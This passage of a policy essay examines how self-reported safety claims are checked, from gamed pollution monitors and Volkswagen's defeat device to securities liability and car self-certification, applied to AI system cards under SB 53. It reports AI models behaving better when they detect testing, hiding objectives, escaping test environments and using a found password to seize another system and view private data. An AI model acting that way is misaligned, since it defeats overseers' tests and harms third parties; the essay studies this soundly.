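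The test can raise suspicion across thousands of plants with little effort, but it cannot distinguish lying from rounding every estimate to the nearest 500 pounds. It would also miss a consistent lie, such as every plant reporting exactly half its true emissions, because the first digits would still follow Benford's law. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the same law to reports on lead around a change in regulation and found that the reports had become more accurate, which they describe as a puzzle.

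A plant can report a reduction that exists only on paper without intending to deceive anyone. If it replaces one estimation formula with another, it may report 20% less solvent while operating exactly as before. In *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), Natan and Miller surveyed plants by telephone to ask how far changes in operations and production levels explained their reported reductions. A survey can uncover reasons that an air monitor cannot, but it depends on honest answers from the companies whose reports are in doubt.

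### Methane leaks and honest errors

Reports can contain large errors even when nobody intends to mislead, as with methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates these emissions mainly by counting wells, valves, compressors and other equipment, and multiplying each count by an average emission rate. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) instead used measurements taken at or near facilities and checked the results against measurements from aircraft. It estimated that the industry emitted 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the EPA's inventory showed.

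Evan Sherwin and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap in *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements*. Aircraft surveyed six regions that produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Emissions averaged about 3% of the gas produced there, roughly three times the rate in the government's national inventory. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of well-site emissions.

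That concentration helps explain why the official method fails. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites and the official rate is one ton of methane per site each year, so it reports 1,000 tons. If 990 sites leak one ton each but the other ten have broken equipment and leak 100 tons each, the true total is 1,990 tons. The company has followed the approved method correctly and reported about half its emissions.

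Aerial surveys also have weaknesses. An aircraft observes each site only briefly, so researchers must assume that the many sites they see together represent a typical year. They must also estimate leaks too small for their instruments to detect. The regions Sherwin and colleagues studied were not a random sample of the country, so the comparison with a national rate is imprecise. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but emissions measured from the ground and from the air were both well above the official figures.

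Carbon dioxide from power stations and factories is much easier to report accurately than methane, because a company can calculate most of it from the fuel it buys. The estimated 8% reduction after Britain's carbon disclosure rule is therefore based on more reliable data than a similar reduction in reported methane would be.

### Pollution when nobody is measuring

Independent measurement can also mislead if polluters know when it will happen. Under the Clean Air Act, many American air monitors operate only one day in six, on a schedule that EPA announces in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data, which cover the other days too, and found that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse when the monitors were off.

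The gap came from a temporary reduction in pollution on monitored days. The reduction was strongest when pollution was high and a city was at greater risk of breaking federal standards. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

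Suppose a plant emits 100 kilograms on each of five ordinary days and 80 on the sixth, when the monitor is running. Its true average is about 97 kilograms a day, but the average on monitored days is 80. The readings are accurate, and an honest official could publish them.

Satellites measure the haze over an area, not one company's emissions, so Zou could not identify who cut back. But the six-day cycle rules out most innocent explanations. Weather does not follow it, and weekly routines cannot explain it because monitored days fall on each day of the week in turn.

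Some operators also appear to switch off their monitors when pollution is expected to be high. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether monitors stopped sampling on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters of similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Because some monitors in such a large group will look suspicious by chance, they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests and looked for clusters. These patterns still cannot prove what the operators intended.

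### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Zou noted in an early draft of his study that polluters sometimes show a "surprising ability to temporarily hide polluting activities during regulatory testing". Volkswagen, for example, built its cars to hide their pollution during regulatory tests.

American emissions law, unlike American vehicle safety law, requires approval before sale. EPA must certify that a model meets the limits, but the carmaker runs most of the tests behind its application. It drives a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and sends EPA the results. EPA repeats the tests for some models.

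From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Because the software responded to the test itself, EPA could not have found the excess emissions by repeating the test in the laboratory.

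Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars as they drove around California. Gregory Thompson and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Hills and hard acceleration can raise any car's emissions, but they could hardly explain such a large excess given the BMW's results. Still, a test of three cars could not show whether the cause was a defect or deliberate cheating.

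Regulators took more than a year to find out. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 480,000 of the cars were in the United States, and Volkswagen said the software was in about 11 million worldwide. Most of those were in Europe, where authorities had also approved them.

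Approval before sale failed here because the authorities judged cars by laboratory results that Volkswagen had learned to control. A disclosure rule would have done no better, since Volkswagen would have published the same results. But the power to refuse approval helped end the fraud, because regulators could use it to penalise the company before they could prove what it had done. An agency that could only fine companies for proven falsehoods could not have done this.

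### What a ban on false statements can reach

Misstatement liability is well suited to what the Gujarat auditors did. They recorded readings they had not taken or knew to be wrong, and a recheck could expose them. Without rechecks, the same law had little effect, even though the board could end a dishonest auditor's career.

The methane estimates are different because a company can be wrong by half without anyone acting dishonestly. SB 53's good-faith exception would protect an AI developer that made a similar honest error, if its method was reasonable. Larger penalties would not make the developer's report more accurate, and might lead it to say less. It needs a better way to measure. The protection should weaken as knowledge improves, because a method that was reasonable before anyone had checked it may no longer be reasonable once independent measurements have shown it to be badly wrong.

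If a plant runs more cleanly every sixth day, when the monitor is running, the monitor's reading is true and the plant may not have made any statement at all. Volkswagen's laboratory figures were also accurate measurements of how its cars ran during the test. American law could punish the company because legislators had anticipated that a maker might design a product to behave differently during a test. The law specifically banned software that defeats emissions controls and required carmakers to describe such software in their applications.

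SB 53 has no rule of that kind for AI tests. A court might still find a report misleading if the developer trained a model to pass a familiar safety test and published the score, knowing that it overstated the model's safety. But a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested, without its developer intending or knowing this. The published score would then be accurate and the developer sincere, and liability would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have checked for this.

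## Litigation records: how often false statements are caught and what penalties deter

Courts have had little time to decide what counts as a materially false statement under SB 53, but they have been deciding the same question about companies' statements to investors since the 1930s. Economists have used those cases to estimate how many false statements are discovered and whether lawsuits prevent them. A few of the cases followed fatal accidents and concerned statements about the safety of dams, aircraft and mines.

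### Two routes to liability

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement contained a material error when it took effect, or was misleading because of what it left out. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't use that defence.

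Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. An investor who paid $50 in the offering and sold at $30 after the truth came out would claim $20 a share. If the company proved that a general market slump caused $5 of the fall, the investor would get $15.

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers almost any public statement that could influence people trading a company's shares, including one on a web page or in an interview. Lawsuits under it are also much harder to win, because investors must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth emerged.

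Since 1995, investors have also had to set out specific facts that support a "strong inference" of that state of mind before they can demand the company's internal documents. This can be impossible for investors to do alone, so many rely on a government investigation to make the facts public (Strauss, *Is Everything Securities Fraud?*, 2022). A whistleblower can also help. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that a former employee's lawsuit can count as the moment the truth came out if its allegations are plausible (Mayer Brown, *Reversing Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2020).

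In 2024, the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can. A developer that publishes nothing about its biological tests is therefore less exposed to investor lawsuits under the rule than one that publishes four clean results and hides a bad fifth.

The SEC can sue as well. It doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, and for false statements made in selling securities it can win by proving negligence.

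### Material facts, forecasts and puffery

In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

Under this materiality test, a grave danger to the public can count as immaterial. If a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill thousands of people and wipe out the company's shareholders, the shareholders' expected loss is 0.1% of their investment. Courts use no fixed cut-off, but accountants often start by presuming that an error below 5% is immaterial, so the company could argue that investors would not have cared. SB 53 also punishes only material falsehoods, and a court applying it will have to decide whose judgement determines what is material.

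Under the 1995 law, investors cannot sue over a forecast or plan that came with meaningful warnings, or one whose speaker did not know it was false. This protection does not cover statements about present facts, cases brought by the SEC or a company's first public share offering. However, courts have long given similar protection to forecasts in a prospectus that warns specifically about what could go wrong. An opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate", can be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it or conceals facts that undermine its basis.

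Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, meaning assurances too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna, which had told investors that it had policies for complying with regulations and devoted significant resources to compliance. Regulators had found serious compliance failures, but the court thought the statements too generic to have misled anyone.

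### How many false statements come to light

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms until its conviction in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier.

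Consider a hypothetical 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies that had committed fraud equally often. If extra scrutiny exposes 30 frauds in the first group and ordinary scrutiny exposes 10 in the second, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most one fraud in three. The true share could be lower, because even the new auditors would have missed some.

Dyck and colleagues found that about one in three corporate frauds is detected. They estimated that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Earlier research had put the figure between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The estimate relies on the assumption that clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen had been no more dishonest than other companies. If Andersen had attracted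 dishonest clients, the extra frauds found among them would partly reflect that dishonesty, and the ordinary detection rate would be higher than one in three.

Detecting a false statement does not always lead to a penalty. If California detected a third of developers' false statements and won two thirds of the resulting cases, developers would pay penalties for only 22% of their false statements.

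False safety claims about AI may be harder to detect than false financial statements. A new auditor can re-examine a company's financial records, but nobody has to rerun a developer's tests on a model it has kept private. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, although they may not have access to the version without safeguards that the developer tested.

Employees are a more likely source of exposure. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or stood to receive a reward. Reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases.

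California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but offers them no reward. The SEC's whistleblower programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit deters

In July 1999, the Ninth Circuit unexpectedly made fraud suits much harder to bring. In a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, it required investors to set out facts suggesting "deliberate recklessness", a stricter test than other appeals courts used. Hopkins (2012) explains in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* that the court had previously been among the easiest places to sue. More than 85% of these suits end up in the company's home district, so the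 ruling mattered mainly to companies based in the western states, and companies elsewhere could serve as a comparison group.

Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, found that restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, became more common at the western companies relative to the others. The 2012 version of the study also found that the western companies reported more revenue that depended on managers' judgement, and that investors reacted less to revenue surprises, as if they trusted the figures less.

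The increase in restatements was concentrated among companies whose shares had done worst when the ruling came out, and among those most likely to face well-founded suits. The dot-com boom ended within a year of the ruling, and the Ninth Circuit includes Silicon Valley, so young technology companies there might have had to correct more of their accounts anyway. But the end of the boom would not obviously concentrate the increase in those two groups.

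Other research on shareholder suits is mixed. Chen et al. (2022) found that the threat of being sued made companies' accounting more conservative, meaning that they recognised bad news sooner than good. Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2019) also studied the Silicon Graphics ruling and found that it did not lead managers to manipulate earnings excessively. The studies measured different things, so their results may be compatible. On balance, the threat of a suit probably prevents some misreporting, at least in financial accounts, where detailed rules and outside auditors make a falsehood relatively easy to prove.

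Deterrence would probably be stronger if the people who made false statements paid the settlements themselves. Hopkins reports that directors and executives personally contribute about 0.4% of settlements on average, and that companies and their insurers pay most of the rest. Gary Winnick, who founded the telecommunications company Global Crossing, made one of the largest personal payments on record, $55 million. He had sold more than $730 million of the company's shares before it collapsed.

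When a company pays, its current shareholders bear the cost, and the money goes to people who bought shares while the false statement was inflating the price. A large pension fund often belongs to both groups, so it is partly paying itself, minus lawyers' fees. Shareholders who receive money recover only 2% to 3% of their losses.

### Dams, aircraft and coal mines

Strauss read almost 500 securities class actions from 2010 to 2015 and found that in about 16.5% of them, roughly 80 cases, the most direct victims were not the shareholders who sued. Courts dismissed these suits less often than the others, and the average settlement was more than twice as large. In about a fifth of these suits, shareholders recovered money but neither the direct victims nor any regulator did. The suits may therefore punish some misconduct that would otherwise go unpunished, but Strauss cautions that companies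 may have settled some weak claims just to be rid of them.

In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Its owner, Vale, had assured investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams had certificates of stability. According to the complaint that the SEC filed in 2022, Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Engineers measure a dam's stability by dividing its strength by the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. Vale's experts had recommended a minimum of 1.3, but the dam scored about 1.09. When an outside firm would not certify the dam, Vale replaced it with one that would.

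Vale settled with the SEC in March 2023 for $55.9 million, more than four years after the collapse. It had already agreed to pay about $7 billion in Brazil for the damage, so the American penalty for misleading investors added less than 1% to that amount.

Boeing's case began with the crash of a 737 MAX in Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed. A month later, Boeing issued a press release assuring the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited the release. The SEC found that an internal review had already identified MCAS as a continuing safety issue and that Boeing had begun to redesign it. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Muilenburg then said that nothing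 had slipped through the certification process, although Boeing had found documents suggesting that it had not told regulators everything about MCAS.

In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million, less than its average daily revenue in 2018. Muilenburg, who had left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits, agreed to pay $1 million. The SEC accused them only of negligence, and neither admitted nor denied its findings. A candid press release in November 2018 might have led airlines or regulators to ground the aircraft before the second crash, but the SEC could only penalize the misleading release afterward.

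Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, though that suit concerned conduct more than statements. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, which required Boeing to add a director with relevant safety expertise.

Massey Energy owned the Upper Big Branch mine, where an explosion in April 2010 killed 29 miners. The company had told investors that safety came first and that its rate of injuries causing lost work had reached a record low. Federal investigators later found that the mine had about twice as many accidents as it reported. Managers also recorded hazards in a private book but left them out of the official one.

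Investors led by a Massachusetts public pension fund sued after the explosion. A federal judge refused to dismiss their case in 2012, and Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed the next year to pay them $265 million. Alpha's agreement with federal prosecutors provided $1.5 million for each dead miner's family, or $43.5 million in all, though the families also settled separate claims. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, served a year in prison for conspiring to break safety rules. But the jury acquitted him of misleading investors with a statement, issued days after the explosion, that the company strove to comply with all regulations at all times.

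The court actions against all three companies followed the deaths. This delay is hard to avoid in private suits, because investors can recover only for a loss, and a hidden danger does not lower the share price until it becomes known, often because it has killed somebody. The SEC does not have to show a loss, so it could have acted sooner, but it would have had to find out what engineers and mine managers knew. These cases cannot show how many companies told the truth for fear of a similar suit, because deterred companies leave no court record.

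### Two sentences from a system card

To compare the doctrines, suppose a publicly traded AI developer's system card contains this sentence: "Forty novices using the model completed no more steps of a virus-growing task than forty using a search engine." In fact, the group with the model completed twice as many steps.

The sentence states a fact about a finished test, so neither the puffery doctrine nor the protection for forecasts applies. If the managers responsible for the system card had seen the real result, investors could argue that the managers acted knowingly. Investors would also have to show that the result was material, perhaps because it would have delayed the release or led large customers to withdraw, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. If an analyst had swapped two columns of data by mistake, a claim under Rule 10b-5 would fail. Section 11 would allow a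 claim despite the mistake, but only if the sentence was in the company's registration statement, and system cards are normally separate documents.

Under SB 53, California would not have to prove any loss to investors. An honest mistake would be lawful if it was also reasonable, but swapping two columns in the release's most important test might not count as reasonable.

Suppose the system card contains only the sentence "We are committed to industry-leading safeguards against biological misuse," and the developer has just halved the team that builds those safeguards. A court would very probably call the sentence puffery, because no measurement could show it to be false. SB 53 does not mention puffery, but a defendant could argue that a statement too vague to mislead an investor is also too vague to mislead anyone else.

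Securities law would treat a promise such as "We will repeat this test before every release" as a forecast, so investors would have to prove that the developer already knew it would not keep the promise. If the developer put the same words in its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to run the test.

### What Anthropic's share offering changes

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and sold them in November. Buyers paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the notice, required on every such filing, that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy.

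*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without proper safeguards. It wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warned that its ability to measure how well models follow human intentions "may decline" because they were getting better at hiding their objectives (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026).

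Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. Four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems because an error had left the environment connected to the internet. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes these failures as previously undisclosed. One model used a password it had found to take control of another organisation's system and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

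California's incident rule probably would not have made Anthropic report these events, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Securities law gave it a stronger reason to disclose them, because the Ninth Circuit has held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. Anthropic therefore wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

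A false statement in the filing could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million. If exposure of a material falsehood pushed the shares down to $73, buyers' claims under section 11 could reach $10 on each of 980 million shares, or $9.8 billion. That is an upper limit, because some buyers would already have sold at a profit and others might be unable to trace their shares to the offering. The shares also closed their first day at $97.17, so they would have to fall more than $14 from there before section 11 damages began.

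Rule 10b-5 already applied when Anthropic sold shares privately, but there are now many more potential plaintiffs, and a public share price makes it possible for them to show a loss. The next system card or safety framework could become evidence in a lawsuit. Employees also have more reason to speak up. If the SEC imposed a penalty as large as Boeing's, a whistleblower could receive between $20 million and $60 million.

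However, the warnings reduce Anthropic's legal exposure. An investor who has read that the safeguards "are incomplete" will struggle to argue that the company promised complete ones. Such a warning can be true and legally useful without revealing which safeguard is weak or how often it fails.

Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings are plausible, because a company selling shares needs to list every risk it might later be sued over and still look like a good investment. Anthropic also listed precautions among the risks. It had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection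 against theft, and it warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes AI's risks to investors, and Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. An injured member of the public has a less certain claim than an investor who relied on a false statement, because the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, as Anthropic told investors. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

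Outside shareholders will have little direct control over the company. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Unhappy investors can sell or sue, but they cannot replace the board. This protects managers from impatient shareholders who want less safety spending, and equally from shareholders who want more.

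Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which also develop AI models, have been subject to these rules for years, but their size makes an AI safety claim less likely to be material. A $20 billion loss from a hidden flaw would be a fifth of the value of a $100 billion company that sells only AI models. The same loss would be less than 1% of the value of a $3 trillion company that earns most of its money from advertising or software, although the danger to the public is the same.

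## The safety record of vehicle self-certification

Since the late 1960s, American carmakers have certified that their own vehicles meet government safety standards, without prior approval. Researchers can therefore study decades of crash statistics and several well-documented attempts to hide a danger.

### How self-certification works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the system, which has four steps:

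1. NHTSA writes a performance standard, which fixes a result and leaves the design to the maker. In a frontal crash test at up to 35 mph, for example, an average-sized belted dummy's head-injury score may not exceed 700. The first standard, for seat belts, took effect in March 1967, according to NHTSA.
2. The maker decides whether its vehicle complies and attaches a label saying that it does. The official test procedures apply to the government's own testing, as NHTSA (2020) explains, so a maker may rely on a simulation or a different test.
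3. NHTSA buys a sample of new vehicles and tests them, as it has done since 1968.
4. A maker that finds a breach of a standard, or a safety defect, must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate, order a recall and seek fines.

A maker breaks the law if it certifies a vehicle when reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was false. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements is similar. A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, because the standards cover only some of its parts and the tests use new vehicles. The duty to report defects is meant to deal with the remaining dangers.

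If self-certification has worked well for cars, the government's standards may be much of the reason. A carmaker whose crash-test results exceed an injury limit cannot raise the limit, whereas an AI developer can do something close to that by amending its own safety framework.

### How many lives the standards saved

The most detailed estimate, by NHTSA statistician Kahane (2015) in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, is that seat belts, airbags, stronger doors and other safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. He attributed 547,938 of them, or 89%, to equipment covered by a standard already in effect, and the rest to voluntary improvements.

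Prevented deaths can't be counted directly, so Kahane estimated them from the number of people who died. His example starts with 1,000 drivers who would have died in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy cut deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and airbags cut those by 25.3%, to 381. For every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in modern cars, Kahane inferred that the three technologies had saved 619 others. He took the percentages from earlier NHTSA studies, many of which compared cars built just before and just after a model received the equipment.

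How much credit belongs to standards rather than voluntary improvements is less certain. Suppose 30% of new cars had side airbags when NHTSA proposed to require them, and all new cars had them a few years later. Kahane's method would credit the standard with the airbags in every car built after it took effect, including cars that would have had them anyway. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, would permanently count the original 30% as voluntary and credit the standard with the other 70%. By this stricter method, standards accounted for 63% of the net benefits of safety technology from 1968 to 2019. That share may still be too high, since more manufacturers might have added the technology without a standard.

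NHTSA's publicity did not always distinguish deaths prevented by the standards from deaths prevented by all safety technologies, including voluntary ones. Collision Repair's *Half-Century Study* reported that the standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths. Kahane's total for all the technologies would have reached about that number by 2019.

Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved, but they work only when people wear them. The annual number of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, mainly because states began requiring people to buckle up. Carmakers had certified the belts years earlier, but the benefit depended on separate laws that regulated drivers.

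### Whether drivers cancelled out the benefit

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died in later years without the standards, and found that actual deaths roughly matched the prediction. He argued that the standards saved some people inside cars, but that drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians.

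Kahane's method cannot rule this out. Suppose a device halves a driver's chance of dying in a serious crash, but drivers respond by having twice as many serious crashes. If 100 drivers died before, 100 still die. Kahane would still calculate that the device saved 100 lives, because he takes the number of crashes as given. In a shorter paper on the same work, he calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that the survivors exist when nobody can identify them. He adds that without safer cars, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people.

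Peltzman's result also depended on the form of his equations. When John Graham and Steven Garber (1984) made reasonable changes to that form, the standards appeared to save lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used differences in when states passed seat-belt laws to estimate the effect of belts. They found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant sign that people who wore them drove more carelessly.

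Researchers still dispute how much seat belts reduce deaths. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that studies of crashes usually find reductions of 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations find reductions of about 10%. They prefer the lower figure because cautious people are more likely to buckle up and crash data leave out everyone who avoided a crash.

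Part of that gap may arise because the studies measure different things. If a belt halves the risk of death and a law leads 20 more people in every 100 to wear one, total deaths fall by only about 10%. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge this difference but do not think it explains the gap. If they are right, and every NHTSA estimate is four times too high, the standards would still have saved about 137,000 of the lives that Kahane credited to them.

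The standards therefore very probably saved many lives, and manufacturers evidently installed working equipment without an official approving each model first. But a seat belt protects its wearer equally well no matter who certified it, so these figures cannot show whether prior approval would have worked better or worse.

### Published crash-test scores

Since the 1979 model year, NHTSA has also crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 mph and published the results. The test was then 5 mph faster than the one in the federal standard, and a car with a poor score could stay on the market.

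Makers studied the films and measurements, and many redesigned their belts, seats and steering assemblies. According to Kahane, belted drivers of cars from the 1983 to 1986 model years were 20% less likely to die in a head-on collision with another car than belted drivers of the 1979 to 1982 models. The comparison adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex. No major new standard for frontal crashes took effect in those years, so publicity is a plausible cause. But NHTSA tested the whole market, so there was no comparison group, and makers might have made some of the changes anyway.

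The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 to encourage improvements beyond the federal standards. The share of new vehicles rated good in its test of partial frontal collisions rose from 24% in the 2000 model year to 86% in 2007. IIHS estimates that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute was judging its own programme, and it calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good ratings had never risen, so the total includes lives saved by improvements that would have happened without the ratings.

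Car safety rating programmes are among the better evidence that publication can improve safety conduct without a legal limit. They had two advantages over a system card: an outsider ran the tests, and every maker faced the same ones. Car buyers also had a personal reason to care about the results.

### American and European cars compared

Under European type approval, a national authority or its designated testing company checks each new model against European rules. If the model passes, the maker certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. The maker can choose which country's authority to use and often pays the testing company, which creates some of the same temptations as the old audit system in Gujarat.

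Americans die on the roads at more than twice the European rate. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives NHTSA's estimate of 36,640 American deaths in 2025, or about 107 per million people. But Americans drive more, in larger vehicles and on different roads, so these death rates cannot show which system produces safer cars.

In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) attempted a fairer comparison. They combined detailed crash records from the United States and Europe, adjusted the definitions to match, and estimated occupants' risk of serious injury in similar crashes. According to the 2018 journal version, they needed records with medical data and the vehicle's change in speed on impact, which indicates how severe the crash was.

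Neither group of vehicles was safer throughout:

| Situation | Vehicles with the better result |
|---|---|
| Frontal and side crashes | European |
| Rollovers | American |
| Lane changes, because of the driver's mirror | European |
| Making pedestrians visible with headlamps | American |

The car industry commissioned the study, and Planetizen (2025) reports a European advantage of 33% in common front and side crashes. Whether European cars are safer overall depends on the mix of crashes. Suppose 100 people are seriously injured in American cars, 80 in front and side crashes and 20 in rollovers, and that European cars would cut the front and side injuries by 33% but double the rollover injuries. Switching to European cars would then prevent 26 injuries and cause 20. If only 5 of the 100 injuries came from rollovers, switching would prevent 31 and cause 5.

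The study also could not separate the effect of the certification method from the effect of the rules themselves. For example, Europe has required car fronts to be designed to protect pedestrians since the mid-2000s, while the United States had no equivalent requirement when Planetizen made its comparison. Europe could have kept this stricter rule under American-style self-certification. The roads also differed, and each set of records covered only the cars sold in that market. A good test of type approval would compare cars built to identical standards under the two systems, but Flannagan and colleagues had no such cars to study.

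### General Motors, Takata and Toyota

In three of the best-known failures of the American system, companies concealed defects. None of these cases centred on a false certificate of compliance with a federal standard.

| Company | Delay | Deaths | Main penalties | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | About nine years from early engineering reports to the 2014 recall | 124, by the count of its compensation fund | $35 million to NHTSA; $900 million to settle criminal charges | A bereaved family's lawsuit |
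| Takata | About 15 years from the first false data to its admission of a defect in 2015 | At least 28 in the United States | Up to $200 million to NHTSA; $1 billion in a criminal case | Exploding airbags, then former employees and journalists |
| Toyota | About two years from the first floor-mat recall to the main recalls | Four that NHTSA had verified by mid-2010, out of about 90 alleged | $48.8 million to NHTSA in 2010; $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge | A recorded emergency call from a fatal crash |

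General Motors used an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags just before a crash. Engineers knew by 2005 that the cars stalled, but they treated stalling as an inconvenience, and for years the company failed to connect the switch with the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made that connection in a 2007 crash report. NHTSA had the report too, but decided that year not to open an investigation.

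In 2013, an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, compared her car's ignition switch with a newer one. GM had changed the part in 2006 without changing its number, which made the improvement hard to trace. Prosecutors accused the company of hiding the defect from NHTSA between about spring 2012 and February 2014. A ban on false statements could cover that period, but it fits the earlier years poorly because GM's staff had misunderstood the danger then.

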